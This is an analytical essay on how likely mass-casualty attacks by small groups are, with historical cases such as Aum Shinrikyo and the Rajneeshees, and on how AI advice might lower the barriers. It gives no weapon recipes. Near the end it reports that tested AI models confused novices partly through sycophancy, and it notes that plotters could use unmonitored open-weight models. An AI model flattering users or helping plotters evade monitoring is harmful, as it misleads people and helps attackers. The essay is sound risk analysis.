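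Sotos also hoped to explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of aliens in a galaxy with so many stars. Cooper (2013) had already proposed a similar explanation in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*. Cooper argued that every community of organisms that becomes capable of space travel will almost immediately use its computers to reverse-engineer its own genetic chemistry, and will destroy itself when some individual designs an omnicidal pathogen. Sotos calculated that only one civilization in 10^24 would remain after 80 times the median survival time, since the number halves with each median survival time. He found this compatible with the Great Filter, Robin Hanson's name for whatever prevents nearly all lifeless matter from giving rise to civilizations that spread through space.

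This explanation works only if hardly any civilization has a much lower P than the rest. Suppose 99% of civilizations have the same P and the other 1% have one a hundred times smaller, perhaps because their members are more peaceful. After 80 times the median survival time of the ordinary civilizations, more than half of the peaceful ones survive. That leaves about one in 175 of all civilizations, compared with about one in 10^24 if they all had the ordinary P.

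*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) raised the same objection to all theories in which aliens destroy themselves. According to the paper, if only 99% did so, that would do little to resolve the paradox. Such theories also make strong claims about the motives of all aliens, although people don't know that much about their own world. The paper concluded that the paradox gives no reason for pessimism about humanity's survival. If that is right, the fact that we haven't found aliens can't help anyone estimate P.

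### Attempts that influence one another

The expected number of attempts is Np even if people influence one another, as long as p includes the effects of that influence. But the formula for the chance of at least one attempt assumes that people act independently. If they do, and the expected number is one attempt a year, 63% of years will have at least one. If attempts instead come in bursts of ten, with one burst a decade on average, the expected number is the same, but only about 10% of years will have any.

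Whether clustering makes attacks more dangerous depends on the weapon. If one release of a contagious pathogen could end civilization, nine more in the same year would add little harm, so for a given average number of attempts per year, the world is safer if they cluster. Bostrom's "easy nukes" are different because it would take hundreds of attackers to bring down civilization. With an average of one attacker a year, hundreds might strike in the same year if they copied one another, but practically never would if they acted independently.

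Imitation can also add attempts. If each attempt inspires half of another on average, every original attempt leads to a total of two (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on). If each inspires one or more, attempts keep accumulating until arrests, new defenses or a shortage of willing people stops them. But the first attack of a new kind has to come from someone who would act without an example, so a rate based on past attacks that includes imitators will overstate the chance that such an attack ever happens.

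Influence can reduce the number of attempts too. One attack may lead the police to watch for the next, or frighten dealers into refusing suspicious customers. Conspiracy also breaks the assumption of independence, because fifty members of one group may make only one attempt, and one informer can stop them all.

### When nobody knows the rate

The calculations so far have treated p as known. Suppose instead that a billion people are capable and that p is equally likely to be one in a hundred million or one in a trillion. The higher rate would mean an average of ten attempts a year, making at least one almost certain, while the lower rate would mean an average of one every thousand years. The overall chance of at least one attempt this year is the average of nearly 100% and 0.1%, or about 50%.

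Averaging the two rates first gives a different answer. The average is about five in a billion, so the expected number of attempts is five and the formula gives a more than 99% chance of an attempt. The expected number is correct, but nearly all of it comes from the dangerous case, and the ten attempts expected there don't make an attempt any more likely in the safe case. Even over a century, when the average rate makes an attempt practically certain, the correct chance is about 55%.

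Sandberg and colleagues show how large this error can become when a model multiplies many uncertain factors. In a simplified version of the Drake equation, they multiply nine factors to get the chance that a civilization arises around a given star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the average, 0.1, for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 expected civilizations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy would then be 3.7 × 10^−44. When they instead draw the nine factors at random repeatedly, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time.

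They also recombined other researchers' published estimates for the factors of the real equation. The number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy came to 53 million on average, but the median was 100 and there was a 30% chance that the number was below one. A few combinations with very high results produced the high average. An expected number of attacks can mislead in the same way if most of it comes from a small chance that the rate is very high.

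The effect is milder for the three filters between planning and attack. If 1,000 people plan an attack and each filter lets through exactly a tenth of those who reach it, the chance of at least one completed attack is 63%. If each filter could let through any share from 0 to 20%, with every value equally likely, the expected number of attacks is still one, but the chance of at least one falls to about 46%. More filters or wider ranges would lower that chance further.

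Sotos remarks that variation in P always shortens a civilization's survival. This is true when P varies between people. If ten people each have a 10% chance of attacking, the chance that none attacks is 35%. If five of them have a 20% chance and the other five have none, the average is still 10%, but the chance that nobody attacks falls to 33%. If one person is certain to attack and the others never would, that chance falls to zero.

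For very rare acts, such differences between people hardly matter. If a million people each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting, the chance that none acts is 36.79%. If a thousand of them each have a one-in-a-thousand chance and the rest would never act, it is 36.77%. The fact that nearly everyone would refuse under any circumstances therefore doesn't undermine the argument, because the formula requires only the right average, with those people counted as zeros.

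Sotos's remark does not hold when the spread comes from uncertainty about the rate for the whole population. If a dangerous rate and a safe rate are equally likely, as in the example, the chance of a year without an attempt is about 50%, compared with less than 1% at the average rate. Likewise, a civilization that might have a very low P is more likely to last many centuries than one that certainly has the average P.

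This kind of uncertainty is reassuring only by comparison with the average rate. Many people would choose a middle value between one in a hundred million and one in a trillion by counting zeros, which gives one in ten billion. At that rate, a billion capable people would make an average of 0.1 attempts a year, with about a 10% chance of at least one. Allowing for the uncertainty raises that chance to 50%. A moderate best guess therefore underestimates the danger if it ignores the possibility that the true rate is a hundred times higher.

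Experience can reduce the uncertainty, but only slowly while few people are able to carry out an attack. If a billion people were able to, one year without an attempt would nearly rule out the dangerous rate, because the chance of such a year at that rate is only 1 in 22,000. Suppose instead that 30,000 specialists (an invented number) have been able to for fifty years, which comes to 1.5 million person-years. Even at the dangerous rate, there would be a 98.5% chance that none of them had made an attempt, so the lack of attempts would be only slightly more likely at the safe rate.

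A statistical rule of thumb is that if nothing has happened in n person-years, rates above about 3/n are implausible, because they would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. For the 30,000 specialists, the limit is two in a million per year. At that limit, a billion people could still make up to 2,000 attempts a year. The limit might not even apply to them, since people who gain the ability from AI may be more or less willing to use it than specialists are. Widening access gradually would provide better evidence, but it would take a long time. Even at the dangerous rate, ten million capable people would make no attempts in 90% of years, and there would be a 37% chance of a decade without one.

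## Wanting many deaths and wanting everyone dead

A per-person rate is hard to interpret without knowing which people it includes. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, quotes an interview in which the philosopher Toby Ord applies the argument about large populations to biotechnology and counts people with "omnicidal tendencies". But someone who wants to kill a few thousand strangers, extort money from a government or publicize a cause might release the same pathogen and kill far more people than they intended.

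The harm from guns and ordinary bombs ends when the attack does. The number of deaths depends on what the attacker wants, how hard he tries and how quickly others stop him, and even a very ambitious attacker seldom kills many people. Officials and researchers use the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for violence linked to online networks that celebrate killing. Manemann (2026) writes in *Eine neue Herausforderung für die Terrorismusbekämpfung* that the main aim of such violence is to do as much harm as possible. PERIL, a lab that studies extremism, has counted 210 such plots and attacks between 2014 and mid-November 2026. Just over half were carried out, and PERIL's *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026) puts the deaths at 228, or about two per attack.

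Suppose instead that an attacker releases a disease and that each sick person infects two others. A single case leads to about a million new cases in the twentieth round of infection. An attacker who begins with one case is only about seven rounds behind one who begins with a hundred, so the death toll depends less on the attacker's effort than on the disease and the public response. The toll can also fall far short of what the attacker wanted, because the outbreak dies out if each sick person infects fewer than one other on average.

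Which people to count therefore depends on the weapon. In a group of 101 people, a hundred might want a limited number of deaths, or a ransom, and one might want everyone dead. If they can get only guns, that one person is not much more dangerous than the others. If all of them would release a contagious disease, any of the 101 might start a pandemic, but a count of omnicidal people would include only one of them.

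### Aims and tools

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, lists four aims that people willing to cause a global catastrophe might have:

1. Kill a large part of the human population.
2. Destroy civilization.
3. Trigger worldwide violence or an apocalyptic war.
4. Cause human extinction.

Someone may want to kill many people, end industrial civilization, or kill everyone. Many people with such aims have only one of them as their ultimate goal, though somebody could have several. Torres, a philosopher who studies existential risk, treats aims as largely independent of motives. Radical environmentalists, for example, can agree that people are ruining nature and still want different things. The Finnish activist Pentti Linkola said he would sacrifice himself to press a button if it meant that millions of people would die. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wanted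 to end industrial civilization but not the human species. Of these three examples, only the Gaia Liberation Front, a group that described humanity as a cancer, wanted human extinction. Aum Shinrikyo hoped to set off a war that its own followers would survive.

In an earlier paper, *Agential Risks*, Torres (2016) complained that researchers had studied dangerous technologies in detail but lumped their possible users together as "terrorists" or "psychopaths". A weapon causes a catastrophe only when somebody uses it, and Torres calls this pairing of user and weapon an "agent-tool coupling". Torres imagines one world with peaceful inhabitants and many technologies that could wipe them out, and another with warlike inhabitants and only one such technology. Somebody who looked only at the technologies would wrongly think the second world was safer.

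Torres then asks who would press a "doomsday button" that killed everybody. The person would have to want every other human dead and not care about their own survival. That rules out most states and political terrorists, and Torres knew of no notable group that had combined both traits. Thirty-nine members of the Heaven's Gate cult killed themselves in 1997, expecting to board a spacecraft, but they did not try to kill the rest of humanity. Aum was willing to kill outsiders but expected its own members to live.

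Torres thinks the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed the button. That is a guess, and pressing a button takes a second, whereas someone preparing a real weapon has time to lose interest or get caught. The button also has only one possible result, but someone who releases a pathogen hoping for a limited disaster could cause an unlimited one without being suicidal or omnicidal. Torres recognizes this danger too, giving the example of a state that tries to work out how many nuclear missiles would defeat its enemies without causing a nuclear winter that kills everyone.

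People's aims also affect which weapons they would want. *Who would destroy the world?* (Torres, 2016) gives the example of someone who wants to end all suffering. This person has reason to prefer a weapon very likely to kill everyone, because one that killed half of humanity would leave the other half suffering. Someone like Kaczynski would have reason to reject a weapon that destroyed nature along with the factories.

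### Ideologies that endorse extinction

In *Existential Terrorism*, the terrorism researchers Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will want to exterminate humanity. They find some reassurance in how hard that would be, and it would be much harder for one person than for several. Several people can work together only if most of them want the same thing. Romance, family loyalty or a taste for excitement may draw someone into ordinary terrorism, but they doubt that such motives would often persuade anyone to help end the world. A group would need a shared ideology, and few ideologies have human extinction as a goal. This reassurance would weaken if AI let one person do work that now takes a team.

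The first ideology they consider is apocalyptic religion. Its believers think a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Many expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild, while others accept that everyone will die but trust that souls will live on. The danger comes from believers who think they must start the destruction themselves. Most believers are content to wait for God to do it, so the number of people who expect the end times is a very poor guide to the number who would bring them about. Torres cites a 2010 poll in which 41% of Americans thought Jesus would definitely or probably return by 2050.

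Misanthropic environmentalists believe that other species would be better off without humans. Besides the Gaia Liberation Front, Kallenborn and Ackerman mention a 1989 item in *Earth First! Journal* that called for research into a virus that would kill only people. It is hard to know how seriously to take such writings, because the item used a scatological joke name for the human species and the Gaia Liberation Front subtitled its manifesto "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's satire about eating babies. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement wants humanity to disappear but rejects violence and coercion.

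The third ideology holds that life is mostly or entirely suffering. Negative utilitarianism is the moral view that people should above all reduce suffering. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart objected that it would approve of a "benevolent world-exploder", who ends all suffering by painlessly killing everyone who could suffer. As of 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not seen a violent group or individual explicitly adopt the view.

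In May 2025 a 25-year-old man exploded a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Writings attributed to him cited negative utilitarianism, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. They also gave the goal of "sterilizing this planet of the disease of life". Pozzoli (2025), in *Murder of the Universe?*, identifies his ideology as efilism ("life" spelled backwards, plus "-ism"), which holds that exterminating all conscious beings would be good.

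Efilism grew out of antinatalism, the much milder view that it is wrong to have children. A related view, pro-mortalism, holds that it is better to stop existing, and researchers disagree about how dangerous it is. Pozzoli says that pro-mortalists oppose harming others, while *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) describes them as wanting conscious beings to die soon, whether voluntarily or not. An estimate of potential attackers based on the number of believers would therefore vary widely between these two definitions.

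The philosophy's role in the bombing is also unclear. Brian Levin, who founded the Center for the Study of Hate and Extremism, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the antinatalist movement to which the bomber linked condemns violence. Levin saw a hopeless, suicidal young man who had distorted an obscure doctrine to justify his death. The bomber had said he wanted attention for his beliefs, and he chose the clinic because it symbolized birth. The clinic's director told the AP, in a report that Fortune carried, that it had no patients that day. The case shows that someone who wants all life to end may also be willing to use violence, but not that he would have spent months on a more destructive weapon or that he was trying to kill as many people as he could.

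### Three routes to global catastrophe

Anyone who wants everyone dead also needs a way to kill them. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three ways terrorists might cause "existential harm", by which they mean human extinction or the worldwide collapse of civilization.

The most obvious route is a direct attack. Of the weapons that exist today, Kallenborn and Ackerman think only engineered pathogens could plausibly let terrorists threaten humanity's survival by themselves. They call such organisms "the ultimate asymmetric weapon" for a small group. Even so, the natural limits on disease and the ability of societies to respond would make this very difficult. A terrorist group could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear bombs to end civilization, so it would have to provoke a war between nuclear states. That plan would work only in a severe crisis, and only if political and military leaders reacted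 as the terrorists hoped.

Terrorists could also sabotage a defense against some other catastrophe. If a huge asteroid were about to hit the Earth, sabotaging the mission to deflect it could kill everyone. An ordinary terrorist group might have the skills to do this, but it would work only if an asteroid was already on its way and there was no time for a second mission. Most other defenses can survive an interruption. If an attack broke up a climate summit, world leaders could hold another one a few weeks later.

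The last possibility, "systemic harm", can occur without anyone wishing to end the world. After a terrorist attack with an engineered pathogen, for example, governments might restrict biological research so severely that scientists could not stop a later, worse pandemic. A major power might also become so absorbed in fighting terrorism that it neglected other dangers. In either case, a second catastrophe would have to occur before governments corrected their mistake.

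A direct attack therefore takes extraordinary ability, while the easier routes depend on unusual timing. *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, a shorter version of the argument from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, refers to "the alignment of rare contingencies". Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

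They wrote this in 2023, and they named AI as one of the advances that might lower the barriers considerably. AI would not lower them all equally, since expert advice might reduce the skill needed for a biological attack but can't put an asteroid on a collision course. The most outdated part of their estimate is therefore the part about pathogens, where lack of ability was the main reason for doubt. Their conclusion also has little bearing on smaller disasters. A deliberate outbreak that killed ten million people would be thousands of times deadlier than any terrorist attack in history, but civilization would almost certainly survive it.

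### Attackers who want less than they might cause

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events in which all or almost all humans die. Critch and Tsimerman sort these events first by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, by whether the intent belonged to a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. They count an event as intentional even if the killers wanted only some people to die. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who commits one deliberate murder and kills bystanders in the process is guilty of murdering them all.

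"Intentional omnicide" in this sense therefore does not require an intent to kill everyone. Critch, an AI researcher, and Tsimerman, a mathematician, tell a story for each category. In one, a robotics company is fighting several governments. It releases lethal pathogens around the world and keeps the vaccine, both to protect its employees and to bargain for their safety. The company wants a deal, but the bargaining fails and most of humanity dies. In another, states fight a war with automated weapons that keep escalating after their leaders want to stop. Only the story about individuals involves people who set out to kill everyone. They variously want justice for past genocides, a fresh start for AI without human flaws, an end to suffering, or the feeling of ultimate power.

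These stories illustrate what could happen, but they have no probabilities attached. Most extortionists and terrorists also have good reason to reject the company's plan. As Torres points out, the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wrecking global society, and the Islamic State could not have ruled the Middle East after destroying it. North Korea's leaders need land and subjects to control. Most political violence is committed on behalf of some group, and a contagious disease would probably reach that group too.

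This reluctance could offset much of the extra danger from people with limited aims, but it would have to be very widespread to remove all of that danger. In the earlier example of a hundred people with limited aims and one who wants everyone dead, if 90 of the hundred refused to use a contagious weapon, the remaining ten would still outnumber the omnicidal person. Even if 99 refused, half of the people willing to start an outbreak would have a limited aim. Nobody has measured what share would actually refuse. Reluctance is likely to be weakest among people who expect a vaccine or God to protect their own side, who underestimate how dangerous the weapon is, or who plan to die anyway.

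The comparison depends on effort as well as the number of willing people, because someone who wants everyone dead would presumably work harder to make a weapon as deadly as possible. That extra effort matters most for extinction, which is much harder to cause than the collapse of civilization. If a catastrophe killed 99% of the world's eight billion people, 80 million would remain. If it killed 99.99%, 800,000 would remain, some in isolated places that a disease might never reach. Civilization could collapse long before deaths reached that level.

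In May 2025 the research organization RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which considered nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering. It concluded that extinction was not plausible in any of the three cases "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome" (quoted in The Sociable), and that even such an actor would have to overcome significant constraints. If RAND is right, Ord's narrow count is roughly right for extinction. It is far too narrow for a pandemic that kills millions, because someone who wanted much less than extinction could start one.

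### Would omnicidal people appear in the record?

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, thinks people who want to kill everyone deserve special attention because we can learn so little about them from past attacks. The worst attack by a small group, on September 11, 2001, killed about 3,000 people, and the worst biological one, the anthrax letters, killed five. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (jefftk, 2023), Kaufman argued that these numbers come mostly from people who used terror as a political tool. He worried about a different sort of person, who cares deeply about animals or suffering and decides that the world would be better without humans. Such a person would see a small attack as pointless cruelty that brought extinction no closer. They would do nothing until they could kill everyone, so their absence from the record would not show that they don't exist.

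This is a good reason to be careful with historical rates, but it also makes Kaufman's claim hard to check, since such people would look the same as people who never meant any harm. The Palm Springs bomber later did not behave as Kaufman expected. He wanted all life to end but still carried out a small attack, because he thought it would publicize his views. Kaufman also believed that extinctionist views were disproportionately common among serious, engineering-minded people, some of whom would have the patience to work in secret for years. He offered no data for this. If he was right, people willing to kill everyone are more able than average, which is the reverse of what Amodei suspects.

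One reply to Kaufman was that capable people with limited aims are the greater danger. Some might risk the collapse of civilization to get what they want, without wanting or trying to cause extinction. Many of them probably have far more money and help than anyone who wants everybody dead. On this view, the number of omnicidal people who pose a threat depends on how much organization the weapon requires. There may be none if it takes a large institution, and a few if it takes a small, disciplined group. If anyone could do it on a whim, the world would be in serious trouble.

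The person who replied thought that killing everyone was still closer to requiring an institution than an individual. Kaufman expected that, if nothing changed, a single smart and reasonably dedicated person, perhaps another Kaczynski, would eventually be able to do it. By then, equally capable people who wanted only revenge or a ransom could also get the same weapon.

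## Groups that tried to kill on a mass scale

If mass killing still takes an organization, the groups that have tried it should show where the difficulty lies. The fullest record concerns Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The best account of its weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his team interviewed former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned these leaders in detail about biological weapons before. The Japanese authorities had cared more about the chemical weapons, which had killed people.

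### How Aum turned to mass killing

Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, who later renamed himself Shoko Asahara. In 1985 he predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally that Aum should hasten it. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he expected to emerge from it as a new Jesus Christ. He therefore intended to kill an enormous number of people, but not everyone.

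The violence escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult a few months later, members strangled him. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the cult's opponents, along with his wife and one-year-old son (The Japan Times, 2020). Bleek thinks each crime made the killers less inhibited about committing the next, and made it harder for them to leave because they were now criminals too.

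Aum then ran in Japan's 1990 parliamentary elections, spending millions of dollars and winning hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation triggered the group's shift from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. But Asahara had already asked his disciples to name the most potent poison while he was planning Sakamoto's murder, so the defeat probably sped up a change that had already begun.

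The scholar of religion Susumu Shimazono identifies several beliefs in Aum that invited violence. Members worshipped their leader intensely, regarded reality as an illusion and people as masses of data that could be manipulated, and held a distorted form of Buddhism that justified violence as a means. These beliefs help explain how followers excused what they did, but they would be poor predictors of who will kill, because most people in Aum held some version of them and never attacked anyone.

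Estimates of Aum's membership differ widely. Bleek gives about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. The Japan Times adds 30,000 to 50,000 in Russia, while a University of Pittsburgh lecture puts the worldwide total at only 20,000 to 40,000. The per-person rate depends on a much smaller group, the dozen or so people in the inner circle who carried out the murders and the chemical and biological attacks. Their leader alone decided to kill on a mass scale, and they obeyed him. Other members staffed the weapons plants, often without knowing what the plants were for. After the police raided the cult in 1995, 80% to 90% of the members left, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*.

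The Pittsburgh lecture puts Aum's net worth in March 1995 at about $1.5 billion. The cult was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, although most were young and inexperienced. It also wasted much effort. Members bought land in Australia hoping to mine uranium, and visited an archive in Serbia to study the inventor Nikola Tesla's writings on machines that cause earthquakes.

### The germ attacks that nobody noticed

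In early 1990 Aum brewed huge amounts of a yellow liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, an extremely potent bacterial poison. Members sprayed it from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, and the police did not notice the attacks. The cult had good reason to expect the liquid to be harmless, since mice given it had shown no ill effects and a member who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but showed no sign of poisoning.

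That fall, police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase. The police did not know that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but Aum's leaders assumed a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities. They did not return to biology in earnest until 1992, when they chose anthrax. They obtained a kind of the bacteria used in vaccines, and two members said later that the team knew this and planned to make it lethal through "genetic engineering". In 1993 members spread the material from the roof of a building in a residential neighborhood. Neighbors complained of the smell, and police collected samples, which nobody tested until after the subway attack. The Council on Foreign Relations cites a *New York Times* investigation that counted at least nine attempted biological attacks, all failures.

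Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained as a virologist, but both projects used bacteria. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the study's launch, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Danzig and colleagues found that the cult's hierarchy gave power and resources to some people poorly placed to judge the weapons programs. Aum had plenty of money but little practical skill with bacteria, and secrecy limited the expertise it could draw on. Leaders also exaggerated progress on their pet projects to please Asahara.

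Asahara had his own explanation. He concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### Sarin

Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Danzig said that a properly trained person could "follow the recipe" in chemistry, without the feel for living things that biology requires. On June 27, 1994, members released sarin from a specially equipped vehicle in the city of Matsumoto, where judges were hearing a case against the cult. *Other Violent Incidents*, from Japan's Ministry of Justice, puts the toll at eight dead and about 140 injured. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims.

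On March 20, 1995, five two-person teams attacked trains on three subway lines during the morning rush hour, according to the arms control specialist Tucker. They punctured plastic bags of sarin and left the liquid to evaporate. The ministry counts 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. Transformer reports 50 severe injuries and 14 deaths, including that of a woman who died in 2020 after 25 years of disability.

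The attack could have been far worse. David Manheim told Transformer that Aum had not worked out where and how to release the gas, and the article suggests that today's AI might have prevented the mistake. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) give a different explanation in the second edition of their study. Aum expected a police raid within days and rushed the attack to disrupt it. It had destroyed a purer stock of sarin months earlier for fear of discovery, so it had to make more quickly. The Matsumoto attack supports their account. Aum had used a more effective way to spread the gas there nine months before, so its leaders already knew, without AI, that the subway method was crude.

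The subway attack is a poor measure of what Aum could have done with more time. Asahara had wanted to bring on the end of the world, but with this attack he was trying to hold off the police. His larger program was also in trouble, because the main sarin plant was out of service after an accident the previous summer and an effort to hire Russian weapons engineers had failed.

Police raided Aum's buildings two days after the attack and arrested Asahara in May. Japan executed him and twelve of his followers in 2018. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints the study's summary, which describes the police pursuit of Aum before the attack as "remarkably lax". Officers had evidence that the cult was making chemical weapons, but no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Even so, the few times police acted or seemed about to act, they seriously disrupted the weapons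 work.

### R.I.S.E., the Rajneeshees and al-Qaeda

R.I.S.E., a group in Chicago, came closer than Aum to wanting everyone dead. Its founders, Steven Pera and Allen Schwandner, were college students aged 18 and 19. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative, the group wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small band of environmentally minded revolutionaries. Pera had some access to laboratories and grew bacteria. The pair later narrowed their target to the Chicago area and considered contaminating the water supply, although ordinary water treatment would probably have protected the city. They recruited only a handful of people, two of whom went to the authorities. Police arrested the founders in January 1972, before they had harmed anyone, and both fled to Cuba while on bail.

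The Rajneeshees, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, had a commune of several thousand people in rural Oregon. In 1984 some of its leaders wanted to win a county election by making other voters too sick to vote. As a trial run, they contaminated salad bars in the town of The Dalles with salmonella. At least 751 people fell ill and nobody died. About a dozen people took part in the plot, and a nurse who ran the commune's medical services led the laboratory work. The group did not repeat the attack on election day. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant workers until the following year, when Rajneesh accused his former secretary, Ma Anand Sheela. She and the nurse went to prison.

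This attack harmed more people than any other biological attack by these groups, and it was also the least ambitious. A nurse with a small laboratory could grow the germ, a common one that seldom kills healthy adults. The case is weak evidence of how many people would use a deadly germ, because the plotters chose one that would keep voters at home.

Al-Qaeda wanted to kill Americans in very large numbers, to drive the United States out of Muslim countries and to take revenge. In 1998 its leader, Osama bin Laden, called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. The group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan a few years earlier but seems to have fallen for a scam. In 1999 bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started a small chemical and biological program. He wrote in a memo that al-Qaeda had become aware of such weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to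 make, the same sort of warning that Asahara had decided was a trap.

Thousands of men passed through al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan, but only a few worked on biological weapons. They included a Pakistani government microbiologist and, later, Yazid Sufaat, a Malaysian with an American science degree. The American invasion in late 2001 ended the work, and no one has shown that it had produced a usable weapon by then. Al-Qaeda had already carried out the September 11 attacks, which required men willing to die, a few of whom had learned to fly at ordinary flight schools.

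### Does the record of failure reassure?

Many people find these failures comforting because if Aum could not infect one person with a fortune, its own scientists and years of nearly undisturbed work, an angry individual with a laptop seems unlikely to manage it. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, argued that Aum's experience shows germ weapons are much harder to make and use than alarming public accounts implied. He also thought a paranoid cult prone to fantasy was badly suited to the task.

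Bleek adds that Aum's biological weapons effort failed for several reasons, each sufficient on its own. The cult probably never had a dangerous microbe. Even with one, the cult would probably have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members, and spread it effectively.

People who fear AI draw a different lesson from the same record. They argue that Asahara had the will, money and followers, and kept trying for five years, but lacked the competence that Amodei and Nielsen both expect AI to supply. Danzig and his colleagues also warn in their summary that failed attempts may be a sign of activity that will succeed if the group persists. Aum continued despite many accidents, and within five years of spraying Tokyo with a harmless liquid it was killing people with a nerve agent. Fox News quotes the study as saying that terrorists "need time", which they use for trial and error.

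Both lessons depend on why the groups failed. Good advice could have prevented failures that came mainly from ignorance, but it would have done much less about haste, vanity or a change of plan.

### Which failures could advice have fixed?

Aum showed its ignorance most clearly in its choice of expert, a virologist who worked on bacteria. He would have gained a lot from a patient adviser who could answer his questions, and AI systems now give that kind of help. How much he would have gained depends on how far conversation can replace practice. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, compares two groups of attackers in Britain. In 2007, a group that included medical doctors tried to set off car bombs and failed. The institute describes the bombers of 2005 as petty criminals who had the necessary skills. Their attacks on London's transport system killed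 56 people, including themselves. The doctors were far better educated but had less relevant practice. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risk, suspects that some of what people call hands-on knowledge is a mass of small facts that no human can hold in mind at once. If so, a model could pass on more of it than Danzig's remark about a "hands-on feel" implies.

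AI might help even more with the conflict between secrecy and skill. Aum's leaders did most of the sensitive work themselves, which kept the secret but cut them off from people who knew more. R.I.S.E. brought in a few recruits, and two of them informed on it. If each recruit had a one-in-ten chance of going to the police (an invented figure), a plot that needed ten recruits would stay secret 35% of the time. If AI advice reduced the number to three, it would stay secret 73% of the time. AI could help in this way only if the company providing it wasn't watching for such conversations, or if the plotters used an open-weight model that nobody monitored. Aum would also still have needed people to build its plants and drive its trucks.

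The cult's self-deception would have been harder to correct. Aum's leaders didn't need an expert to tell them the liquid didn't work, because mice stayed healthy and a man climbed out of the tank unharmed. They sprayed it anyway. They worshipped Asahara, and bad news displeased him. A frank AI adviser might have told Endo that his product was worthless, but Endo would still have had to tell Asahara. A flattering adviser could have made things worse. According to Transformer, experts who tested leading models in early 2026 found that the models could confuse novices, partly because they were sycophantic. Newer models may be less so. A lone actor has no leader to please, but he can still deceive himself about whether his weapon works.

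Advice could also have changed which weapon Aum chose. An honest expert in 1990 might well have told Asahara to give up on biological weapons. That would have spared the cult years of wasted effort, and it could have put some of the money and people into sarin sooner. Better advice would then have made Aum more dangerous without making biological weapons any easier to produce. The same adviser might also have steered al-Qaeda away from its laboratory, but al-Qaeda already had a deadlier plan.

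Good advice from the start might have helped Aum learn fast enough to have a large and reliable supply of sarin before March 1995, when it thought the police were about to arrive and no adviser could have given it more time. Faster learning might also have helped al-Qaeda, whose program was only about two years old when the war ended it. Speed seems important to me because Aum's trial and error gave the police most of their chances to interfere, even though they wasted nearly all of them.

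Expert help would have changed little for the Rajneeshees. Their weapon did what they wanted, and it killed no one because they were not trying to kill.

The record supports a moderate version of the fear that AI would help such groups. Aum's biological program failed partly because the group lacked knowledge, and its leaders would have used a better adviser if they had trusted one. Its sarin program killed people but fell short mainly because of accidents, fear of the police and a rushed final attack.

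### What a handful of cases can't show

We know about these cases because someone discovered them, and they could easily have gone undetected. No outsider recognized Aum's germ attacks as attacks until the police investigated the cult for its use of sarin. The Oregon poisoning was blamed on poor hygiene for a year. A US presidential commission concluded in 2005 that al-Qaeda's biological program had been further along than intelligence agencies knew before the invasion of Afghanistan. Other groups may have tried something similar, failed quietly and given up. If so, historians are undercounting attempts and overestimating how often groups that try end up harming anyone.

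Even the evidence on Aum, the best-studied case, has gaps. Danzig's team relied heavily on prisoners' memories, some of them of events nearly twenty years earlier, and warned that their account contained uncertainties. They thought that judging Aum's abilities at the time would have been much harder, and that partial knowledge would probably have misled anyone who tried.

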